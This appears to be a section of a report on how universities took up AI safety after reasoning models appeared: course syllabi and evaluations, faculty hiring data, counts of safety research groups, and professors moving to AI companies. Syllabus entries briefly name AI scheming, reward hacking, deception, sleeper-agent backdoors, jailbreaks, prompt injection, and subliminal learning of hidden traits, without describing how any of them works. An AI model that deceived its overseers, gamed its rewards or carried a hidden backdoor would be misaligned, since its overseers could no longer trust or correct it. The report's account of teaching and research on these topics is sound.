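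| Date (2025) | Topic | Guests' employers |
|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Introduction | – |
| September 11 | How developers train language models | – |
| September 18 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and security | Anthropic (two guests) |
| September 25 | Written specifications of how a model should behave | – |
| October 2 | Content policies | OpenAI |
| October 9 | Recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) | – |
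| October 16 | Capabilities and safety | – |
| October 23 | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Redwood Research, Apollo Research |
| October 30 | Economic impacts | OpenAI |
| November 6 | Interpretability | OpenAI (two guests), Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| November 13 | Emotional reliance and persuasion | – |
| November 20 | Military and surveillance uses | – |
| December 4 | Possible futures in 2035 | – |

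### How much of the syllabus was new

Any of these thirteen topics could have appeared on a syllabus in early 2024. The material within them is a better test, and three weeks contain something that depends on reasoning models:

- September 11: two of the five required readings are the DeepSeek-R1 paper and *Deliberative Alignment*, about an OpenAI method that trains a reasoning model to recall written safety rules and think about them before answering.
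- September 18: the planned experiment examines how a model responds to jailbreaks at different levels of reasoning effort.
- November 6: chain of thought is one of four subjects in the interpretability class.

Barak could have replaced all of this and still taught the course. No class was specifically about agents, although prompt injection is most dangerous for agents that read web pages or email.

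Six of the seven readings listed for the session on scheming date from 2023 or earlier, even though that session seems the most likely to have changed with the new models. The guests, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn, probably brought newer results.

Much of the newest material had little to do with reasoning models. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in ordinary chatbots. One group's final project, listed on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden trait, such as a liking for owls, from seemingly unrelated data like lists of numbers.

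The syllabus moved further towards the new systems in the course's second year, according to the autumn lecture list in Barak (2026). The class on training language models now also covers "inference", and Nicholas Carlini, who lectured on attacking models in 2025, returned to speak about AI's hacking abilities. Because the course already existed, these changes can only be evidence of a change in subject.

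### How the first year went

A few weeks into the first term, Barak reviewed the course in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. He wrote that the student experiments had gone better than he expected, and that discussions benefited from having scientists, engineers and lawyers in the class. He worried about the balance between technical and philosophical material, and called the course a "tasting menu" because many of its topics deserved their own course.

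In the official evaluation, 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a departmental average of 3.99. They were less happy with the feedback on their work, which scored 3.59. Several complained that they had learned about the projects too late. The teaching staff, who had started the final projects only in early November, agreed. They also thought the course's loose structure worked because most students were at graduate level and cared more about the subject than the grade.

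More than half of the 32 students who answered a question about their plans said the course had affected them "quite a bit" or "very much". This suggests that courses may bring people into safety research, but the evidence is weak because about half the class did not answer and everyone in it had already done a safety experiment to get a place. Some had been involved in AI safety for longer. In Jay, Natalia and Atticus's *CS 2881r AI safety week 1 introduction*, Jay mentions helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group.

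### The dispute over ties to OpenAI

Barak works on OpenAI's alignment team, so he was teaching students to judge the work of his own employer and its competitors. One student complained in the evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of it was speculative. The student wanted far more debate, and thought that posting nearly every class on YouTube kept discussion from becoming too controversial. Critics outside the course worried that a teacher close to OpenAI would concentrate on short-term harms that embarrass companies and dismiss the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

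Barak had disclosed the conflict of interest on the course website before the term began. He promised to discuss models from several companies, told students they could take concerns to Harvard's administration, and said he would count it as a success if they went to work for OpenAI's competitors. In his review he admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods best, but he listed seven confirmed speakers from elsewhere. Others defended the arrangement, arguing that a company job is acceptable if the teacher makes clear how controversial it is. They thought the greater problem was that people who are very worried about AI rarely get to teach in computer science departments.

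The guest list is at least a partial answer to the charge of favouring OpenAI. Of the eleven guests named on the website or in Barak's review, four worked at OpenAI. The syllabus also included a full class on recursive self-improvement. But the student had complained about the industry in general, and eight of the eleven guests came from AI companies. The other three came from independent research groups, and none of the eleven was listed with a university affiliation.

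Of the 29 students who answered, 27 said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. That doesn't show whether the syllabus was balanced, since students new to a field may not notice what a course leaves out. The 2026 guests were more varied and included the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a prominent critic of it.

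Companies can also support courses by providing free tools. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) thanks Thinking Machines for access to its model-training system and adds that sponsorship does not influence grading or content. Without such help, many universities could not afford realistic experiments. Even with a disclaimer, sponsorship could have subtler effects, such as a preference for projects that suit the sponsor's product.

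### Princeton, Oxford, Santa Barbara and Tübingen

Princeton's *COS 598A*, taught by Peter Henderson in spring 2025, has a more direct way to stop students from accepting papers uncritically. Debates about research papers make up 35% of the grade. One student presents a paper, two defend it and two attack it. Critics who call the experiments unconvincing must say which experiments are missing. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate, as conference reviewers would. This format makes students look for weaknesses regardless of who employs their teacher.

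Princeton's course also covered reasoning models soon after they appeared. On March 5, 2025, less than six months after o1-preview came out, Barak gave a guest lecture on making models safer by letting them think for longer. He based it on two preprints from the previous three months. The readings for a week on multi-agent systems combined attacks on agents that operate a computer with older work on simulated agents learning to communicate. Most of the other topics, such as robustness, interpretability, oversight and regulation, did not depend on reasoning models.

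Oxford taught its course over five days in October 2025. Fazl Barez lectured on the alignment problem, training methods, interpretability and the social side of alignment, and a day of guest speakers followed. According to Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), any Oxford student could attend the lectures, but the afternoon labs were only for members of one doctoral programme, who had to take part in them and write 1,500 words on one way that alignment can fail. The second day was due to cover four methods, including deliberative alignment, and the third day's case study was *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's paper from January 2024.

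UC Santa Barbara followed in winter 2026 with a computing course that Galen Pogoncheff taught twice a week, according to its catalogue entry, *AI Alignment* (2026). The title is too general to show whether reasoning models prompted the course.

Tübingen's lecture course is the clearest case of the new systems shaping a course from the start. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) describes an introduction to safety "with a focus on large language models and AI agents". Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, who have research posts in Tübingen, planned it for the summer semester of 2026 as a six-credit master's course with weekly lectures and exercises. As with San Diego's centre, though, agents may have shaped the course's content without being the reason it was created.

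### The Japanese course and its survey

In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe a seven-week graduate course they taught to 35 students at a Japanese science and engineering university in 2024. They probably planned it before o1-preview came out. They say they taught it because generative AI was spreading and had failures such as hallucination, bias and prompt injection. The course looks like a reaction to ChatGPT and the products that followed.

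Students met for three and a half hours every Wednesday. They began with the basics of machine learning and went on to generative models and alignment, with guest talks on agents. Groups each chose a risk, planned how to test for it and proposed ways to reduce it, rather than doing any programming. One group's project later became a workshop paper at ICLR 2025.

At the end of the course the university invited all the students to fill in an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire, and 19 of them did. It had five questions on a five-point scale and two open ones. Converted from percentages to numbers of students, the results were:

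| Question | Highest rating | Second | Middle | Lowest two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood machine learning basics | 13 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Understood the range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Can reason about ethics and safety | 11 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Took an active part | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Satisfied with the course | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 19 students who answered (84%) gave one of the top two ratings for reasoning about ethics and safety, but those sixteen were only 46% of the class. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may be overrepresented and that a single survey of opinions cannot show what effect the course had. They did not test students before and after the course. The written comments are more useful for someone planning a similar course, since several students asked for demonstrations or some coding, and for fewer or deeper guest talks.

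The paper also argues that foreign courses include more technical practice than Japanese ones. The contrast is weaker than the text suggests, because two of the six foreign programmes it compares have the same "Limited" rating for technical practice as most of the Japanese ones. A course in which students plan tests but never run them might also get that rating.

### No count by year

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of AI safety courses, so it is unclear whether their number grew steadily or in a spurt. Some courses existed before 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Course Development Grants* mentions one at Berkeley by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence". Open Philanthropy says it also gave the University of Utah $31,773 to develop a course on human-AI alignment.

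Replies to Barak's request for suggestions mention several more courses. Elad Hazan had taught AI safety at Princeton about two years earlier, and another lecturer had been teaching it in a philosophy department for a couple of years. *Failure modes of teaching AI safety* mentions a lecturer who is about to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time.

The list below puts each course under the first year for which there is a record of it. It leaves out student-run courses and general courses on ethics or trustworthy AI.

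| First record | Courses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Berkeley, Princeton, a philosophy department | 3 |
| 2024 | Stanford, the Japanese course | 2 |
| 2025 | Harvard, Oxford, San Diego | 3 |
| 2026 | Santa Barbara, UMass Amherst, Tübingen, Fields Institute | 4 |

Toronto and Cornell also have courses, but their starting years are uncertain. The total for 2026 is the highest, but this is poor evidence of acceleration because lecturers often take down or overwrite old course pages. Recent courses are therefore easier to find, and some courses in the table may have started before their first record.

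The newest courses don't necessarily cover the newest systems. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, has a week on agency that someone could have taught in nearly the same form in 2020. It covers utility theory, power-seeking and the mathematics of goal-directed behaviour.

A better count would be tedious but feasible. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) describes a 2024 master's thesis that counted AI courses by hand at eighty randomly chosen US research universities. The most common number per university was three. Counting safety courses the same way, using archived catalogues for every year since 2018, would show whether growth sped up after ChatGPT and again after o1-preview. It would also be less biased towards famous universities.

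Degrees are a poor substitute for such a count. In early 2026, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* listed 73 AI majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations at American universities, but a student could complete many of them with little or no study of safety. A degree in AI safety would need several safety courses and enough staff to teach them every year, and most of the universities in the table appear to have only one such course.

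### Courses for credit and reading groups

A count should also separate courses for credit from student reading groups, which often cover the same material. In summer 2026, the MIT student group MAIA ran an eight-week programme on alignment, oversight, interpretability and governance, with trained facilitators. The programme requires no work outside the weekly meetings, according to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Nobody fails, and the university does not have to approve the syllabus or pay a lecturer. Such groups show student interest and can respond to new research within weeks, but they are not evidence that a university has committed itself to the subject.

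Students run Berkeley's "Intro to AI Safety" under the university's DeCal programme, which lets them teach one another for credit. Tan and colleagues include it in their comparison and list its work as readings and two or three small projects. Anyone who counts it as a Berkeley course should count student-led courses elsewhere by the same rule.

### Quick to start, easy to stop

Courses are the quickest academic structure to create because a university needs only a willing lecturer it already employs, a room and a place in the timetable. The lecturer can begin before the course is fully planned. When Harvard's course website first went up, the staff had yet to decide on the assignments, and several of the weekly experiments were still "to be determined". San Diego's data science institute was teaching generative AI safety a year before the university opened its centre for agents.

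Stopping a course is just as easy, because a department only has to leave it off the next timetable, and the lecturer keeps the job and teaches something else. One Harvard student doubted in 2025 that the university's AI safety course would "ever be taught again". That was a reasonable guess, since the class depended so heavily on one professor's contacts, but the course did return. The alignment course at UMass Amherst also returned, with Scott Niekum teaching it in spring 2026, according to UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026). Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists it again for that autumn, also under Niekum.

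Princeton's course has already continued under a second teacher, Henderson, who took up the subject after Hazan. A required course would be even better evidence that the subject is institutionalized. At Harvard, 14 students said they enrolled to meet a degree or departmental requirement, but they could probably have met it with other courses, so Harvard could still drop this one without changing the degree.

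## Faculty posts: Tübingen and the wider job market

Two of the three people who planned Tübingen's 2026 AI safety course had only recently started working in the city. Maksym Andriushchenko arrived on September 1, 2025, almost a year after the release of o1-preview, and Sahar Abdelnabi followed on October 1. If universities take one to three years to fill a post in response to an event, these are about the earliest appointments that reasoning models could have prompted. But both researchers already worked on AI safety or security, and the institute that hired them was recruiting several kinds of AI researchers.

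### Safety groups in Tübingen

Both joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute for AI, as principal investigators. They also lead independent research groups at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center. The details come mainly from Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*:

| | Andriushchenko | Abdelnabi |
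|---|---|---|
| Start date | September 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 |
| Previous job | postdoc at EPFL, a Swiss technical university | AI security researcher at Microsoft |
| Earlier work | testing how robust models are; safety work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others | prompt injection through outside content, a problem that one of her papers was the first to identify |
| New group | AI Safety and Alignment | COMPASS, on safe and cooperative AI agents |

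Jonas Geiping, who teaches the course with them, probably came to Tübingen before they did. Panfilov, whom Geiping and Andriushchenko both advise, was a third-year doctoral student by about the end of 2025. If Geiping advised Panfilov from the start, he was supervising students in Tübingen by about 2023, well before o1-preview.

Both new groups say they will concentrate on AI agents. This continues Abdelnabi's earlier research on prompt injection, to which agents are especially vulnerable. Andriushchenko's doctoral work was further from agents. According to EPFL, it included evaluating robustness and studying why some trained models generalize better than others. So agents led at least one of the two researchers to change topics, but neither was new to the wider field.

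The Tübingen AI Center lists both as group leaders and others, such as Rediet Abebe, as professors. A group leader runs an independent laboratory but does not hold a chair, so these appointments commit the university to less than a professorship in AI safety would.

Outside money also matters. In January 2026 Andriushchenko received $1 million for safety research from Coefficient Giving, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). San Diego's whole centre started with the same amount of cash. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had begun supporting Andriushchenko's doctorate before reasoning models existed, and it now helps to pay for his group.

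### Working back from a start date

Tübingen AI Center does not say when the institute advertised Andriushchenko's post, but the start date limits which AI systems could have influenced the decision:

| Time from opening the search to the first day | Search opens | Newest milestone at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | March 2024 | GPT-4 |
| 12 months | September 2024 | o1-preview, released that month |
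| 9 months | December 2024 | o1-preview, with coding agents beginning to appear |
| 6 months | March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |

The College of New Jersey allows roughly eighteen months for a tenure-track search. A research institute can probably move faster, because it does not need to agree on a teaching load or take a candidate through as many committees. Andriushchenko also finished his doctorate only in 2024 and then worked as a postdoc, so his interviews may well have taken place after o1-preview came out.

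An institution may decide to open a post many months before it decides to give it to a safety researcher. The institute also hired Maximilian Dax, who applies machine learning to science and has worked on gravitational waves, to start in September. Konstantin Rusch and Shiwei Liu joined in June and July, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators to join ELLIS Institute Tübingen in 2025*. Two of these five principal investigators lead groups devoted to safety.

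That pattern looks more like a general expansion in AI than a plan to create two safety posts. In a general search, reasoning models could have influenced which candidates the institute chose, even if it had approved the posts before September 2024.

### Computer science adverts from 2023 to 2026

The best evidence on hiring beyond Tübingen is the computer scientist Craig Wills's annual analysis of American adverts for tenure-track posts in computer science. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments, summarises his results for hires due to begin in 2023 in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*. That count ran to mid-November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a good baseline.

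The 2026 figures come from a weaker source, *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the job board Academic Jobs. It does not name the study behind its figures, but the categories match Wills's. The numbers of AI and security posts below are calculated from the percentages.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions advertising | 437 | 311 |
| Tenure-track posts | close to 1,000 | 588 |
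| Share in AI, data mining and machine learning | 18% | 29% |
| Share in security | 19% | 21% |
| AI posts | about 180 | about 170 |
| Security posts | about 190 | about 120 |

AI's share of the adverts grew by 11 percentage points because departments cut posts in other subjects while the number of AI posts hardly changed. Academic Jobs describes a "surge" in AI positions, but this is true only of their share. The article also reports a 33% drop in all tenure-track posts since 2024, which implies about 880 posts in 2024. Most of the fall therefore came after that year.

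Specialist safety posts are difficult to create in this market. American four-year universities had 11% fewer computer science majors in 2025 than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and departments usually justify new posts by the number of students they teach. Departments still expected to grow, from 4,220 tenure-track computing faculty in the United States and Canada in 2024–25 to 4,721 two years later, according to the same survey chapter. If the 2026 adverts are a good guide, that projection was too high.

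### Why adverts rarely mention safety

Safety is not among the broad areas the adverts use to classify posts, and few individual adverts mention it. The University of Georgia comes close with an assistant professorship with "an Emphasis on AI Security", advertised alongside another in system security. "AI security" usually means protecting AI systems from attack, which is part of AI safety when the attacks cause harm. But it can also mean using AI to defend computer networks, and the short advert doesn't specify which.

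Other adverts list safety as part of a broader field. Johns Hopkins University's Whiting School of Engineering asked for applications by December 1, 2025, in machine learning systems, AI policy, AI for science, and everything else in data science and AI. "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems" is one of seven research clusters in that last category. Washington State University's *Tenured/Tenure-Track Faculty*, an advert for a computer security post, lists "trustworthiness" as one of several related topics. A search for "AI safety" would miss both adverts, although a safety researcher could get either job.

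Temporary jobs can have narrower titles. A listing on Academic Jobs that closed in November 2025 was for a "Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety" at Carnegie Mellon. A postdoc usually works on one professor's project, so the professor can choose the title. A department filling a permanent post has to satisfy colleagues in many fields and wants a large pool of applicants, so it has reason to keep the wording broad.

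Safety hiring could have grown without showing in the adverts. As a rough calculation, suppose that departments choose their AI researchers in proportion to the topics of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences. Safety's share of those papers rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025. About two of the 180 AI posts for 2023 would then have gone to safety researchers, and about ten of the 170 for 2026. Safety hiring would have grown fivefold with no advert mentioning safety and no increase in the number of AI posts.

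The real figures could be higher or lower, since departments may prefer candidates in better-established subjects. An advert also doesn't guarantee a hire, as CRA points out. A better count would start from the people appointed each year and check what they published before and after their appointment.

Philosophy job adverts do name AI. Palmer (2026) reports in *Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* that more than a dozen departments, including those at Purdue and Georgia Tech, had announced searches for AI specialists by mid-October 2026. Joshua Thurow, who chairs a department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, had never seen one area dominate hiring so much. He says administrators are reluctant to approve posts in the humanities, so departments ask for something that will excite them, and "AI is the thing that every university is excited about right now".

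Few of these posts have to be about safety. Palmer's examples of questions philosophers study are what it means to have a mind and what counts as knowledge. Some of the new professors may work on alignment or on how to judge AI systems' values, but a philosopher of perception who writes about language models could fill the same post. Palmer also attributes the demand to the spread of generative AI over the previous four years, which suggests that ChatGPT contributed more to it than reasoning models did.

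### A count of safety groups

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts organisations and their staff instead of job adverts. Its creator found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical part lists 70 organisations. In September 2025, 68 of them were active, with about 620 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). An exponential curve with growth of 21% a year fits the staff numbers best.

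Fourteen of the 70 entries are research groups identified with a particular professor. They account for 101 of the 645 staff positions in the full list, or 16%. The table shows when the groups and the other organisations started:

| Founded | Professor-led groups | Other technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 4 | 9 |
| 2020 and 2021 | 4 | 8 |
| 2022 | 5 | 10 |
| 2023 | 0 | 10 |
| 2024 | 1 | 14 |
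| 2025, to September | 0 | 5 |

If we take the data literally, professors almost stopped founding safety groups when ChatGPT appeared, while companies and nonprofits founded more than ever. The only professor-led group from 2024 or later is Shi Feng's three-person group at George Washington University.

This is hard to believe, given how many safety papers came from outside the established community in those years. One commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that the count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so greatly understates how many people do the work. The creator agreed. Someone who calls themselves a language model researcher but spends half their time on alignment would not be counted.

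Tübingen supports the objection. None of the three people who teach its safety course is on the list, even though Andriushchenko's group has "AI Safety" in its name. His group and Abdelnabi's may have started too late for a list from September 2025, but Geiping's probably started early enough.

The list probably misses new groups more often than old ones. A professor who started in 2024 may have two students and no web page, and may not become known for safety until 2027. The last nine entries are out of chronological order, so the creator may have added them after readers pointed out omissions. The six academic groups among them all date from 2022 or earlier, so readers evidently remembered established groups.

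The list also does not show growth within existing groups, because it gives only one staff figure for each organisation. A laboratory that doubled in 2025 would look as if it had always been that size. The list also contains errors, such as two entries for Apart Research, a nonprofit, with different staff numbers.

A model that the same person fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and the analysis's new estimate is 28% higher. That looks like a spurt, but the newer list also includes organisations that the old one missed. The 2022 forecast also came before most of the reaction to ChatGPT, so even if the excess is real, reasoning models may not have caused it.

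Another commenter thought the curve was starting to flatten in 2025. The creator replied that the year was not over and that some organisations from 2025 were still missing. The list has too many recent gaps to show either a spurt or a slowdown among academics.

### What happened at New York University

The list also includes closures. The only two academic groups to close were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU), which had an estimated five staff. Both closed in 2024.

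The NYU case is less clear than a simple closure. Sam Bowman, who now works on technical safety at Anthropic, led the group from 2022 to 2024. According to his faculty page, his leave from NYU began in 2022, the year the group started, and he stopped accepting new students. He therefore moved to a company long before reasoning models appeared, and he worked mostly elsewhere while leading the group in its early years.

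The group may also have survived. NYU (2026) announced that it had joined a Microsoft programme for testing AI systems and received a $25,000 gift, and named Bowman and the computer scientist He He among its leaders. The announcement is dated July 30, 2026, though that may be the date of a later update. The field growth analysis lists He's own group separately and counts it as active. The most likely explanation is that NYU lost most of one professor's time and kept the rest of its alignment research.

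Bowman is still officially an associate professor at NYU, so a count of faculty who work on AI safety would include him, although he does most of his research for Anthropic. Counts of appointments will therefore overstate academic growth unless they account for faculty on leave.

### Competition from companies

More professors left for AI companies in 2026. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of a report by the technology news site The Information, names several. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July, matter especially for safety because they are known for research on trustworthy machine learning. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year.

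At least 80 current or former professors from all subjects work at four leading AI companies, according to a rough count by The Atlantic cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Even if all 80 had been computer scientists in the United States and Canada, they would equal only about 2% of the tenure-track computer science faculty there. But safety is a small field, so losing two or three professors in a year could offset much of that year's hiring.

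Some departures add to safety research without reducing the amount done at universities. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that, just after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he would join OpenAI's safety division. Toronto lost a leading mathematician, but the number of academics working on safety did not change.

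Pay is an obvious reason to leave a university. The study *Attention and Money Is All You Need* found that, after adjusting for inflation, pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. Pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the top industry researchers went from earning about twice as much to about five times as much. Moves from universities to companies sped up around 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind modern language models, five years before ChatGPT was released.

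Computing power may matter as much to safety researchers. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI considered notable, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing power and budget to do safety research at the frontier, 爱范儿 reports. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 remove only part of universities' disadvantage.

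The main argument for staying in academia is independence. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. People who work for a developer can often learn more about its models but may not be free to publish what they learn. The argument is strongest for evaluation and policy, where the public needs to trust the result, and weaker for new training methods, which others can test for themselves.

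New graduates have been moving in the opposite direction from the professors. These are the first jobs of people who completed doctorates in AI in the United States and Canada, from Stanford HAI:

| Year | Academia | Industry | Government | Academia's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79 | 280 | 3 | 22% |
| 2023 | 103 | 278 | 7 | 27% |
| 2024 | 145 | 288 | 9 | 33% |

The number of graduates entering academia rose by 84% in two years, and the number entering industry by 3%. Universities therefore had more young AI researchers available just as safety papers were multiplying. But the rise began before reasoning models, and most of the 2024 graduates had probably chosen their jobs before o1-preview came out. "Academia" presumably includes temporary postdocs as well as professorships, and the figures do not separate safety from the rest of AI.

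Some researchers also move from companies to universities, as Abdelnabi did from Microsoft, but this seems to be the exception. According to 爱范儿's account of research on American AI researchers, about 70% of those who move to companies are still there five years later. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there. Until they resign, their universities may have to keep their posts open, which makes it harder to hire replacements.
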